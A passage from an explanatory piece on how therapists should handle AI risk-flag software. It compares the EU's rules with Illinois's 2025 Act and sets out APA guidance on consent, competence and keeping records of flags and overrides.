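The reply is persuasive when the therapist has seen a flag, because the flag prompts them to look into the case, but it is much less persuasive when the software misses a case. Discovering that the software misses too many cases takes the records of many patients, which normally only the clinic or vendor has. The EU's rules reflect this better than Illinois's, because they require the developer to make oversight possible and the clinic to train the therapist and monitor the system, so the therapist can concentrate on the patient. The Illinois Act does not shield vendors or clinics from liability under other laws, so a court there could still divide the blame in a similar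 way.

### Consent, competence and records

Professional guidance recommends some things that these laws do not require. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) tells psychologists to put patients' safety first, protect their privacy, promote equity and stay competent in the tools they use. Talbot's (2025) summary on a software vendor's website, *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice*, adds that psychologists should be open with clients about AI, check that a tool has been validated and use it to support their own judgement.

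**Consent.** Illinois's 2025 Act apparently does not require a therapist to get consent for a flag based only on questionnaires, because its consent rule covers recorded or transcribed sessions. But keeping the flag secret from the patient would be hard to reconcile with the association's call for openness. Psychologists in ordinary practice should not copy the Stockholm and Berkshire services, which did not tell patients about the predictions.

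The Act's definition of consent is a good model even where the law does not require it. Under that definition, the client agrees in writing to a specific use of AI and can withdraw the agreement. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent. If a client refuses, the therapist can still read the questionnaire without the prediction.

A psychologist choosing software can use the American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (2026). One of its questions is whether the product comes with a sample consent form or guidance on informed consent, or requires the clinician to confirm that the patient has consented.

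Competence in using a flag should include knowing which outcome it predicts, how often it is right, and whether the developers tested it on similar patients. A trainee may not be able to judge this alone, so the supervisor needs to know it too. The American Psychological Association is revising its ethics code, and a draft lists AI among the activities the code covers. *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the association's August 2026 convention, still listed the revision as a draft.

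The EU's rule on logs is the most specific record-keeping duty here, but a log only shows what the software did. The therapist's own note should record the flag, what they checked, what the patient told them, what they decided and why, and when they will look at the scores again. A note from the same day is the best evidence that an override was reasonable, because it shows what the therapist knew before the outcome. The therapist should include the flag even though it proves they saw the warning, because the software's log may show it anyway and leaving it out would look like concealment.
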